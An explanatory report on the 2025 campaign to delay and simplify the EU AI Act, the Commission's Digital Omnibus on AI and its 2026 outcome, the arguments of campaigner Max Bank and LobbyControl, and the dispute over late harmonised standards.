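# Max Bank, LobbyControl and the 2025 push to delay and simplify the EU AI Act

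## What was the 2025 push to delay and simplify the AI Act?

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties were to start in stages running to August 2027. During 2025, companies, trade associations and some governments asked the EU to suspend those dates, a demand known as "stop the clock". The European Commission publicly refused twice, but on 19 November 2025 it proposed to postpone the most demanding part of the law and loosen some of the rest. LobbyControl, a German organisation that researches lobbying and campaigns for limits on it, opposed the change as deregulation for the benefit of the largest US technology companies. Max Bank worked there as a campaigner until autumn 2025. The amended Act has been in force since 27 July 2026.

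### What the Act requires, and from when

The Act sorts AI by the harm it can do. It has banned a few practices since February 2025, and it places few requirements on most everyday software. The 2025 debate was about high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models.

An AI system can count as high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, and Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples. Lawyers call these stand-alone systems. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, and AI that serves as a safety component in a product they cover, such as a medical device or a lift, can also be high-risk. The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, keep logs, and design the system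 so that a person can oversee it. The supplier must also complete a conformity assessment before selling the system and monitor its performance afterwards. Employers, banks and authorities that use the system have lighter duties. The scope article, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also covers suppliers based outside the EU.

These duties are worded broadly. The detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. Much of the case for delay was that these standards were late.

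General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate rules. Developers must document their models, inform the firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can meet these requirements.

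The AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI were to apply from 2 August 2025, those for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027.

### The calls for a pause

Governments raised the idea of delaying the Act before companies did so in their best-known letter. At a meeting of EU ministers on 5 June 2025, Poland suggested a pause and the Czech Republic wanted one of at least two years, according to IAPP, the association of privacy professionals. The Polish paper cited the "stop the clock" laws with which the EU had already delayed its rules on sustainability reporting and due diligence, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in early June that nobody should rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards were not ready in time, in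 a remark quoted in Stieffatre's *AI Act*. The US government was also applying pressure, and Vice President JD Vance had attacked "excessive" European regulation in February.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google, Intel and Meta, joined the push on 26 June, as EU leaders met in Brussels. In its press release, *AI Act* (2025), CCIA Europe asked the leaders to have the Commission postpone the Act until every missing piece was in place, but didn't say how long the pause should last. It was most concerned about the rules for general-purpose AI, which were five weeks away and still lacked essential guidance. CCIA argued that a rushed start would endanger the €3.4 trillion that the Commission expected AI to add to the EU economy by 2030.

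The chief executives' letter followed on 3 July, organised by the EU AI Champions Initiative, which publishes the full text. It is separate from a letter by founders and investors that had gone out two days earlier, as MLex reported in *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025). The chief executives asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and three of her colleagues for a two-year "clock-stop" before the key obligations took effect, explicitly including both the general-purpose duties due in August 2025 and the high-risk duties due in August 2026. They wanted the pause to give companies time to prepare and the EU time for "further simplification of the new rules". The second purpose goes well beyond waiting for late standards, because it would use the delay to change the law itself.

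The signatories based their argument on competitiveness. They wrote that AI would remake whole industries, as steam power and the Internet had, and that "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" EU rules were holding back both the rise of European AI companies and the use of AI by established ones. They accepted that AI needs regulation, but of a simpler and more practical kind, and they did not ask for repeal. The letter does not estimate what the Act costs or identify any article as the source of the problem. The signatories mention "detailed proposals" without setting them out.

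The signatories include Airbus, ASML, Mistral, Mercedes-Benz, Lufthansa, Siemens Energy, Philips, BNP Paribas, Axa, Carrefour and TotalEnergies, but not Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta or Microsoft. The letter came from European industry, though General Catalyst, a US venture capital firm, leads the initiative that organised it.

The number of signatories depends on the date of the count. The Financial Times reported 44, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). An AFP report carried by SpaceDaily and heise's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* both gave 46. Within days, RCR Wireless's *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* listed 50 organisations. The copy of the letter on the initiative's website in July 2026 had 58 names, 52 for companies and six for associations or the initiative itself. Eight of those organisations, including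 the aerospace and defence association ASD and the image company Freepik, are missing from the RCR Wireless list, most likely because they signed after publication.

### Two refusals, with Draghi in between

The Commission answered the next day. At a press briefing on 4 July, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that there was "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause, because the deadlines were law. But IAPP also quoted a second spokesperson as saying that "all options remain open" for the simplification package due later in the year. Virkkunen had said she would decide by the end of August whether to postpone if standards and guidelines were not ready.

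The final code of practice for general-purpose models came out in July, as the law firm King & Spalding noted, and the duties for those models began on 2 August as planned. After that, the dispute was about high-risk systems.

The most prominent backer of that narrower demand was Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, who had written the 2024 competitiveness report that the chief executives cited. On 16 September 2025, a year after its publication, he spoke in Brussels about what the EU had done with it. In the speech, *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025), he called the AI Act a source of uncertainty, but said that the first rules had landed "without major complications" and that the codes of practice had clarified who is responsible for what. He wanted to pause only the next stage, the high-risk rules, "until we better understand the drawbacks",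 and didn't specify for how long. Kroet and Genovese (2025) reported this for Euronews as a call to pause "the EU rules on AI", which is much broader than what he asked for. Draghi also didn't quantify the Act's burden. The figure he gave just before, that data costs EU firms about 20% more than their US peers, concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

Six days later, on 22 September, the Commission refused again. Yvo Volman, its director for data, told the European Parliament's civil liberties committee that an "overall moratorium" on the Act was not on the table and that the coming package would not completely overhaul it. Kroet's *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* treated this as a rejection. Volman did reject the letter's request, but his statement left room for delaying part of the Act. Regnier's words in July are harder to reconcile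 with what the Commission did next than Volman's are.

### The Digital Omnibus

In the EU, an omnibus is a single proposal that amends several laws at once. The Commission's Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025 consisted of two such proposals. One dealt with data, privacy and cybersecurity, and would change the GDPR and the rules on cookies. The other, the Digital Omnibus on AI (COM(2025) 836), would amend the AI Act and make minor changes to a regulation on civil aviation. The two went through the legislature separately and at very different speeds. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, explains that the AI proposal was urgent because the duties it was meant to postpone would already apply unless the new law was in place before 2 August 2026.

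The Commission proposed that the high-risk rules should start only after it had confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available. Companies would then have six months to comply for stand-alone systems and twelve for AI in products. If the Commission never gave that confirmation, the rules would still start on set final dates. Parliament and the governments later dropped the condition and kept the final dates.

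| Duties | Original start | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Law since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change | 2 August 2025 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | Six months after confirmation, at the latest 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after confirmation, at the latest 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
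| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |

Besides delaying parts of the Act, the proposal would change some of its rules. Companies would no longer have to make sure that their staff understand the AI they work with ("AI literacy"). The Commission and member states would promote such knowledge instead. Mid-sized firms would get the lighter paperwork and more lenient penalties that the Act reserves for small ones. Providers of any AI system, not only high-risk ones, could in exceptional cases process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. The Commission's AI Office would take over supervision of AI inside very large online platforms and of AI systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model.

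The Commission also wanted to drop a registration requirement, a seemingly small change that drew heavy criticism. Under the original Act, a provider whose system falls under Annex III could conclude that it was not high-risk because it performed only a narrow or procedural task, but the provider still had to enter the system in an EU database. Dropping that requirement would also have removed the public record that the company had exempted itself.

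Niestadt reports that the Commission estimated the AI amendments would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of that, €222.75 million, would come from the change to AI literacy. The later dates would save between €68 million and €204 million, and the total appears to assume the top of that range. The Commission published no separate impact assessment, saying the amendments were "technical in nature". Niestadt notes, however, that under an agreement between the EU institutions, proposals in the Commission's work programme should generally have one. In the public call for evidence, which ran from 16 September to 14 October, several business representatives asked for a new timetable for the high-risk rules, while NGOs and citizens disputed the need for one.

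### The outcome

Governments and Parliament accepted the delay with little resistance but reversed several of the other changes. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 13 March 2026. It replaced the moving start date with fixed dates, restored registration in a simplified form, and allowed sensitive data to be used to counter bias only where strictly necessary. It also added a ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, which the Commission had not proposed. Five days later, two parliamentary committees backed a similar text by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions.

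A first attempt at a deal failed in April (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Negotiators reached agreement on 7 May after nine hours of talks. Reuters (2026) described the rules as "watered-down" and cited critics who said Europe was giving in to Big Tech; the Commission called them simpler and friendlier to innovation. According to the consultancy iason, in *EU Council and Parliament Agree to Simplify and Streamline Artificial Intelligence Rules*, the deal restored the registration duty and the strict-necessity test. It also shortened the extra time for marking AI-generated content. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) puts the deadline for older systems at 2 December 2026, four months after the original date instead of the six months the Commission had proposed.

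The Council gave its final approval on 29 June. The new law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. The companies got a 16-month delay for stand-alone high-risk systems, instead of the 24 months sought in their July 2025 letter, and no delay for the general-purpose duties. The delay will affect some products for longer than 16 months, because the Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A later start date therefore exempts more systems unless they are significantly redesigned, though systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline.

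The data part is still under negotiation. The Council of the EU announced its position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the governments rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data and kept the one in the GDPR, but agreed to ease the use of personal data for training AI. The German news site netzpolitik.org headlined Rudl's article *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), or "More AI training, less data protection". Talks between the institutions cannot start until Parliament also has a position. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* on 7 December 2026 that Parliament had paused its work on the file because of a split inside its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party.

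## What did Max Bank argue, and in whose name?

Max Bank published very little about the AI Act itself. His only known long text of 2025 on EU deregulation has two co-authors, came out about two months before the Commission's proposal and mentions the Act once. LobbyControl published its detailed criticism of the proposal after he had left, under other authors' names. There is no known press quotation from Bank on the Act, the chief executives' letter or the Digital Omnibus, though a regional paper or a paywalled newsletter may have printed one. The work that carries his name is a broad case against deregulation and a series of posts about the market power of technology companies.

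### LobbyControl and Bank's work there

LobbyControl, founded in 2005, is a non-profit association in Cologne with its own political aims. According to its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025/2026* (2026), it wants to slow the current wave of EU deregulation and ideally stop it.

LobbyControl's income in 2025 was €2.24 million. About 84% came from individuals' donations and membership fees, and about 10% from two foundations, Schöpflin and Olin. No single donor may supply more than a tenth of its annual budget. It takes no donations from companies, so they have no financial influence over it. But it has a declared position on deregulation, which may affect how it interprets other people's motives.

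Bank worked on economics and trade policy before he turned to technology companies. His speaker biography on pretalx, a site for conference programmes, lists a doctorate from the University of Cologne on political consulting and economic policy in the Adenauer era. He also volunteered in the coordination group of Attac Germany, part of a network critical of globalisation, where he worked on banks and financial markets. In 2016, when he wrote for the Green European Journal about TTIP, the planned trade agreement between the EU and the United States, he specialised in trade at LobbyControl. His author page at Social Europe lists later pieces on lobbying by technology companies, including one supporting a ban on Amazon's lobbyists in the European Parliament.

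He changed employers in autumn 2025. On 1 October he shared a post, evidently LobbyControl's, that still called him one of its campaigners, and his profile on the social network Bluesky named LobbyControl in a copy of 12 October. In a copy of 23 November, the profile of Bank moved LobbyControl to "previously" and named Rebalance Now, a German group that opposes the monopoly power of large companies. A later press release, People vs Big Tech's *Google brings in more than €2 billion per week in EU* (2026), gives his title there as EU Competition Lead. The evidence for the move is thus his own profiles and a release by a coalition, since no announcement by either employer is known. LobbyControl's annual report does not mention his departure. (The Heidi Bank who stepped down as a managing director in 2025 is a different person.)

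Bank had helped to set up his new employer, Rebalance Now. Balanced Economy Project's *Rebalance Now* names him as one of the group's four co-founders, and the group's entry in the German parliament's lobby register, Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2024), dates from 23 December 2023. For almost two years, he was both a campaigner at LobbyControl and a co-founder of Rebalance Now. The two organisations still work together, and by September 2026 their petition for tougher action against Google had 123,700 signatures.

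### The September 2025 article

Bank's long text, *Wenn Schutzregeln fallen* ("When protective rules fall", 2025), appeared in the EU newsletter of the Vienna Chamber of Labour (Arbeiterkammer Wien), which represents employees. Bank wrote it with Nina Katzemich and Felix Duffy, and all three signed as LobbyControl, so readers cannot tell which passages are his. The three last checked their web references on 7 September, nine days before Draghi's speech and ten weeks before the Digital Omnibus. The chief executives' letter was already two months old by then, but they do not mention it.

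They argue that industry lobbying turned the Commission from regulation to deregulation. In her first term, von der Leyen produced the European Green Deal, the main digital laws and a supply chain law. Now, they write, high standards suddenly count as a disadvantage for business. They trace the turn to the Antwerp Declaration of early 2024, in which business associations led by the chemical industry asked for a broad reduction of duties and rules. Von der Leyen attended its presentation and, by their account, announced a year later that she would take up all ten of its recommendations.

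Most of the article is a glossary of six technical-sounding terms that, in the authors' view, conceal a systematic weakening of protection.

They call "competitiveness" a fighting word that serves industry. They say it usually means that companies should face fewer rules so they can compete on the world market. Draghi's 2024 report created an opening for this demand. In their view, the resulting agenda does little for innovation and lowers standards on human rights, data protection and sustainability. It would also loosen merger control to allow "European champions". They add that the public would take on costs to the environment, employees and consumers that companies have so far had to bear.

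They see "simplification" as a cover for weaker control. They point to the Competitiveness Compass, the Commission's economic strategy of January 2025, which announced that the Commission would rely more on trust and less on checks. They expect fewer reporting duties and less monitoring in areas where enforcement is already poor. Europe presents its data protection and chemical safety laws as models, they write, yet authorities hardly check compliance. They cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a warning of where the resulting incentives can lead.

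A separate box deals with the third term, "omnibus". The authors argue that bundling laws makes it hard for outsiders to see what is changing, and that parliaments, though they keep their formal role, come under pressure to approve the package without close examination. The authors fear that this method will become the normal way to change EU law, at the expense of democratic scrutiny and participation. The box covers six procedures already under way, from sustainability reporting to chemicals, and several more that the Commission had announced.

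The AI Act is in that second group, listed with the Data Act and the Open Data Directive as a law under review. The paper adds that here too the trend "could" be towards softer rules. It got the direction right but does not discuss high-risk systems, standards or a delay.

The other terms have less to do with AI. A "28th regime" would give companies with sites in several member states one set of rules alongside the 27 national ones. The authors expect it to undercut national labour and social standards, and cite a warning from the European Trade Union Confederation. "Reality checks" and "implementation dialogues" are meetings in which the Commission asks how its laws work in practice. The authors say that large companies dominate these meetings, and call the result an early-warning system for business interests.

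They name CEFIC (chemicals), BusinessEurope (employers) and the BDI (German industry) as the industry associations that set the direction. They say political support comes from three German conservatives: von der Leyen, Chancellor Friedrich Merz and Manfred Weber, who leads the centre-right group in the European Parliament and, they write, organises the majorities there. In January 2025 the three politicians issued a joint declaration in Berlin on removing "bureaucratic hurdles". The authors also claim, without giving a source, that von der Leyen had to commit to this course before the German Christian Democrats would nominate her again.

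No technology company appears in this account. LobbyControl argued that the Digital Omnibus served Google, Meta or Microsoft, but this article is not enough evidence to attribute that argument to Bank.

### Do the authors answer the other side?

The people who use these words give them a different meaning. EPRS (2025), from the European Parliament's research service, describes the Commission's April 2025 AI plan as a strategy to make Europe a leader in AI, partly by cutting red tape, and links it to Draghi's recommendation on closing the innovation gap with Europe's competitors. Competitiveness in this sense means European companies' ability to develop and use new technology as fast as their rivals. The Commission defines simplification by cost. In a statement quoted in Briefly's *The EU's Digital Omnibus offers relief for ad tech*, it promises to cut administrative burdens by at least 25%,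 and by 35% for small and medium-sized companies, before the end of 2029.

Bank and his co-authors answer part of this. Their point about costs is a real objection to the Commission's target, because a percentage cut in administrative burden measures what companies save but not what the rules achieve. If a reporting duty prevents harm, ending it shifts the burden from the company to whoever is harmed. Their argument about weak enforcement is also about substance. Where authorities rarely inspect, a company's own records may be the only trace of a violation, and fewer records then mean less control, whatever the Commission intends.

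They don't dispute that the innovation gap exists, estimate how much EU rules contribute to it, or say what they would do about it, beyond a passing reference to "real" support for innovation. They cite the Compass but not the Draghi report, and six of their ten notes lead to LobbyControl's own website. They also don't offer a way to tell a duplicate form from a safeguard. Much of their argument is that industry asked for something and the Commission is doing it, so the stated reason must be a pretext. But a demand can serve the people who make it and still be justified. Their argument doesn't account for the complaint that companies could not prepare for the AI Act while its technical standards were missing, which a company can make without wanting any protection removed.

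Researchers without LobbyControl's campaign aims later drew the missing distinction. *A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), written for the Parliament's internal market committee, separates administrative simplification from more substantive changes and finds both in the Commission's package. Among the AI changes, lighter paperwork for mid-sized companies looks like simplification, while the wider permission to process sensitive personal data looks more substantive.

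The objection to the omnibus procedure has held up better than the attack on vocabulary, though for a reason the authors barely mention. The Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, criticised the Commission for presenting substantive changes as technical ones and for using a procedure that let it avoid a comprehensive assessment of their effects. It also called the estimates of cost savings simplistic and one-sided. Oddly, the September article counts the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, among the tools of deregulation. The problem with the Digital Omnibus was that the board had no separate assessment to review.

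The authors' main worry, bundling, applies poorly to the AI proposal, which was almost entirely about one law. Parliament and the governments also reversed several of its changes rather than simply approving it. They worked fast because the deadline for the high-risk rules was approaching. The data proposal, by contrast, does combine several fields of law, and it has stalled.

### Bank's own posts

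Bank came closest to answering the competitiveness argument on his own in January 2025, while he still worked for LobbyControl. Andreas Mundt, the head of Germany's competition authority, had claimed that the GDPR favours Big Tech because it can afford to comply and European companies cannot. Bank replied on the social network Mastodon by asking whether Big Tech had ever really complied. It could even afford not to, he wrote, because it did not need to fear the penalties. He wanted the law enforced more strongly, not weakened, and further measures against market power.

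This argument is better than the one about slogans, because Bank accepts that the burden may be unequal and proposes a remedy. The remedy is incomplete, because strict enforcement would remove the advantage a large company gains by ignoring the law but would not make compliance cheaper for a small one. Bank was also writing about privacy law. He might well say the same of the AI Act, but he is not known to have done so.

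His Bluesky posts in autumn 2025 discuss deregulation and US pressure but do not mention the AI Act. On 9 October he attacked the Social Democrats in the European Parliament for agreeing to weaker sustainability rules for companies. Six days later he commented on a Politico report about pressure to weaken EU rules, including those on chemicals, and described member states, "in particular Germany", as key drivers of deregulation. The emphasis differs slightly from that of the September article, in which industry leads and politicians help.

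On 29 October he shared new figures on technology lobbying from LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, a research group in Brussels, and commented that "market power and lobby power go hand in hand". It is unclear which organisation employed him that day. Two days later he linked to an article on Rebalance Now's website and wrote that US technology companies, with their government's backing, were doing all they could to weaken the enforcement of European rules. He named competition law, the Digital Markets Act, which restrains dominant platforms, and the Digital Services Act, which covers online content. In August he had urged the EU to use its anti-coercion instrument, a trade law against economic blackmail, in response to President Trump's attack on the two digital acts.

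When the Commission presented the Digital Omnibus on 19 November, Bank was at the European Parliament for a discussion of merger guidelines, which he posted about the next day. The 23 November copy of his feed has no post on the omnibus. Its only item about AI policy is a Commission call for views on AI and the Digital Markets Act, which he had reposted in August. He remained focused on competition law. In March 2026, when the EU's competition commissioner met the heads of OpenAI, Meta and Google in California, Bank demanded firm enforcement of competition rules.

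### What LobbyControl published under other names

LobbyControl had worked on the AI Act while Bank was there, though no known evidence ties him to that work. In April 2025, LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory published *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report on the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose models. They found that model developers, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had dedicated workshops with the chairs of the working groups, while civil society organisations and small companies were mostly limited to using emojis to vote on questions. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported that the Commission denied any favouritism.

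In that news story, Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the Commission's "obsession" with simplification and competitiveness was opening the door to Big Tech lobbying. His remark closely resembles the September article, so it is easy to credit to the wrong person. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two groups followed up in June with a complaint to the European Ombudsman, alleging that consultancies helping the Commission with the code had conflicts of interest.

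When the Digital Omnibus arrived, Felix Duffy spoke for LobbyControl. In a press statement from Amnesty International (2025), Duffy said that technology companies had spent years pushing to weaken data protection and the enforcement of EU digital rules, and now seemed to be succeeding. Duffy argued that weak rules increase these companies' power and Europe's dependence on them. The September article, which Duffy co-wrote, had blamed a campaign led by chemical and employers' associations, but in November Duffy blamed one led by Google, Microsoft and Meta.

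LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory developed this second version in *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (January 2026), and LobbyControl repeated it in its annual report that summer. By then Bank had been at Rebalance Now for months.

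## Was there a good reason to postpone the AI Act?

There was a good reason to postpone the high-risk duties. No harmonised standard had legal effect by 2 August 2026, when the rules for stand-alone systems were due to begin. To comply, a company would have had to guess what an authority would accept, and in several countries it was unclear who that authority would be. This argument supports a later date, but not weaker duties. Most opponents of the delay did not deny that the standards were late, but they disagreed about whose fault it was and what companies would do with the extra time.

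### What a missing standard means for a company

The Act does not specify which tests a supplier must run or what error rate is acceptable. Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the harmonised standards that should settle such questions, working at the Commission's request in a joint committee called JTC 21. After a standard is published, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that only this listing gives companies the presumption of conformity.

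A company may also comply without a standard, but then it has to defend its own reading of the law. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes an attempt to certify software that recognises emotions in faces. The researchers worked through a catalogue of checks and concluded that the result was not the conformity assessment the Act requires. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard, would not have been enough either, because it covers how an organisation is managed, not whether a particular system meets the requirements.

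The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the final text of the Act appeared only in July 2024. That left the committee nine months to match its drafts to the law. It missed the deadline, and the Commission set a new one, though sources disagree about the date. A study by Hacker, Kilian and Costas gives 31 August 2025, while the committee's own slides from September 2025, in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), give August 2026. In those slides, the committee projected the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026, so companies would have received them at about the time the duties began, or afterwards.

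In October 2025 the standards bodies took emergency measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard could skip the final formal vote if the public consultation went well. Comments from the consultation would then have to wait for the next version.

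The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, ten weeks after the high-risk duties would have started. It covers quality management, meaning how a supplier organises its work. It does not explain how to test a particular system for bias, which is left to other standards in the programme.

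National authorities and the bodies that carry out conformity assessments were also named late, which Niestadt lists among the problems companies reported to the Commission. These delays matter most where there is no standard, because a company that is unsure how the rules apply to it then has nobody to ask.

### What companies told researchers

The most detailed evidence on compliance comes from *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. In September and October 2025 the researchers held 15 interviews with companies and civil society organisations, and then a workshop with 15 participants. They chose people from different sectors, including banking, health care, car-making and legal services. The German AI Association, which represents AI companies and wanted a delay, supported the study and gave the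 researchers access to its networks.

The study's findings support the case for delay fairly well, although a study of this size can show only what kinds of problem exist, not how common they are or what they cost. Companies generally welcomed the Act's aims but complained that they could not plan. Doreen Soeder of Tiplu, a medical software firm, said her company did not know how it would be audited because no auditing body had been designated. About 35 standards were in preparation, and the companies interviewed estimated that putting just one into practice takes at least 12 months, even with outside help. Without standards, a firm would have to buy expert legal opinions, which a small company can afford less easily than a large one.

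Maria Zerhusen of Empion, which makes recruitment technology, said that the AI Act's requirements were "by no means unfeasible" and that her firm had started risk analyses and testing early. But in the same interview she called compliance "virtually impossible" for smaller companies. She also said that firms that took the law seriously were at a disadvantage, because others ignored it while nobody was enforcing it. Delay makes this worse by giving competitors that did nothing another 16 months to comply.

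Many of the complaints have little to do with time. The online bank N26, for example, said the Act's conformity assessment overlapped by roughly 90% with what German banking supervision already required. A later deadline would not remove that duplication, so N26's complaint is an argument for amending the Act. Companies often argued for amendment and delay together, which is one reason their opponents distrusted the request for more time.

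Hacker and colleagues concluded that the industry's demand for a postponement of, for example, 24 months "appears justified". They suggested starting the duties in August 2027 and enforcing them a year later, or sparing only small firms from enforcement until those firms had time to apply the standards. But they proposed bringing the labelling of AI-generated content forward to February 2026.

Support for a later date also came from outside industry. Niestadt reports that Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, found the extension reasonable. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions, backed tying the deadlines to the standards, though this did not commit it to the rest of the package. It also wanted companies to notify the authorities, where necessary, when they judged their own systems not to be high-risk.

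The German AI Association (2026) overstated its case when it drew on this research. In its March 2026 statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI, it quoted two of the interviewed companies and called their experience "representative", which 15 hand-picked interviews cannot show. It also cited savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 to show the size of the problem. That figure is based on savings of up to €1 billion a year, more than twice the Commission's highest estimate for the AI amendments, so it must include changes to other laws.

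### Did industry cause the delay it complained about?

Six days after the chief executives' letter, 43 organisations and nine individuals answered with an *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). Amnesty International, the consumer organisation BEUC and Corporate Europe Observatory signed it, but LobbyControl did not. The signatories called it "especially regrettable" that parts of industry wanted to pause the Act because standards were missing, since industry actors were "mainly responsible for delaying this process".

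If that were true, it would badly damage the case for delay, but the letter gives no source for it. The nearest footnote is for the previous sentence's claim that industry heavily influenced the standards, and it cites the Corporate Europe Observatory report *Bias baked in*. Influencing what a standard contains is different from causing its delay.

The charge of influence is well supported. Hacker and colleagues write that large companies dominate the standards committees, often with US technology and consulting firms in the majority. Start-ups and civil society groups can seldom spare the staff to take part. Companies with that much influence may have slowed the work, deliberately or by fighting over the text. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, told the researchers, without describing a specific case, that the delays were closely linked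 to economic actors and that it was somewhat hypocritical to cause them and then ask to reopen the debate.

The committee gave other reasons in its slides, including the technical difficulty of the work, the time needed to reach consensus, and a large number of experts who had never drafted a standard. Adam Leon Smith, in *What happened*, adds limited resources and legal requirements that no existing international standard covered. A committee is unlikely to accuse its own members, so its account needs some caution. Still, the nine-month gap between the final law and the first deadline explains much of the delay without any sabotage. The consumer organisation ANEC, which signed the open letter, had worked on the first standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

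Outsiders cannot easily settle this, because they see little of what happens in the committee. The European Ombudsman examined a complaint about the process, which, judging by the dates, probably came from Corporate Europe Observatory. The complainant had asked the Commission which transparency rules apply to the standards bodies and what kinds of experts sit in the committee. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for improvements (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

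So the claim that industry was mainly responsible is unproven. Even if it were true, it would count against the large companies on the committee, not against a small supplier that never had a seat there and would still have had to comply without a standard.

The letter's signatories also pointed out that the Commission had not set up the Advisory Forum, through which civil society is supposed to take part in applying the Act. The forum now exists, and the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* dates that meeting to 16 November 2026.

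### Is delay a lobbying tactic?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl call delay a "tried and tested" tactic of industry. Their best evidence comes from an earlier dispute over the ePrivacy Regulation, a planned law on confidential communications and online tracking. They quote a court document in which Google reported success in "slowing down and delaying" that law together with other companies. This shows that Google has used delay on purpose, but others who ask for more time may have different reasons.

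Their second point is that a pause gives companies time to weaken the Act further. Some companies said so themselves. Roland Busch, the chief executive of Siemens, refused to sign the July 2025 letter because it did not go far enough. (Siemens Energy, a separate company, did sign.) He wanted the EU to revise the substance of the law during the pause rather than only delay it, according to osna.fm's *EU AI Rules Need a Reboot, Say Tech Giants*. Shortly before the deal of May 2026, Busch and the heads of Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia and SAP demanded a radical simplification of EU digital rules, as reported in heise's *Wake-up call from industry*.

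The new dates leave room for another postponement. They are fixed, although the German AI Association had asked for them to adjust automatically if the standards were delayed again. If the remaining standards appear at the end of 2026 and the Commission takes three months to list them, about as long as it took for the first, companies would have about eight months before December 2027. That is less than the year they say they need for a single standard. They could start working from the published text before the listing, but the short time could still be used to argue for a second postponement. The Commission is also conducting a wider review of its digital laws.

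Bering made a different objection that is harder to answer. He expected authorities to enforce the law leniently at first anyway, because they would lack the staff to bring proceedings. Honest companies would therefore have had a grace period without any change in the law. A formal postponement also protects companies that break the rules deliberately and seriously. Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, another civil society group, preferred two years of relaxed enforcement for small and medium-sized firms only. Either approach would have solved much of the problem of missing standards while keeping the duties in force. But companies would have had to rely on the authorities' patience, which would not have satisfied customers who want written assurance of compliance.

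### Do European or US companies gain?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl write that the EU "mistakenly" speaks of benefits for European companies. In their view, weak digital rules strengthen Google, Microsoft and Meta and make it harder for Europe to become less dependent on them.

The list of those who asked for relief does not fit this well. Mistral, which signed the chief executives' letter, is a French developer that competes with the US companies. Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP* names Google and Meta among the companies behind a letter asking for postponement, but that must be a different letter. Siemens was also acting on its own behalf. Busch blamed the Act for contradictions and for overlaps with existing rules, and he called the Data Act, which governs access to data from connected products, "toxic" for digital business models. SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein,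 also wanted the AI rules revised. However, he warned against copying the US rush to build data centres and said that no customer's AI project had failed for lack of computing capacity.

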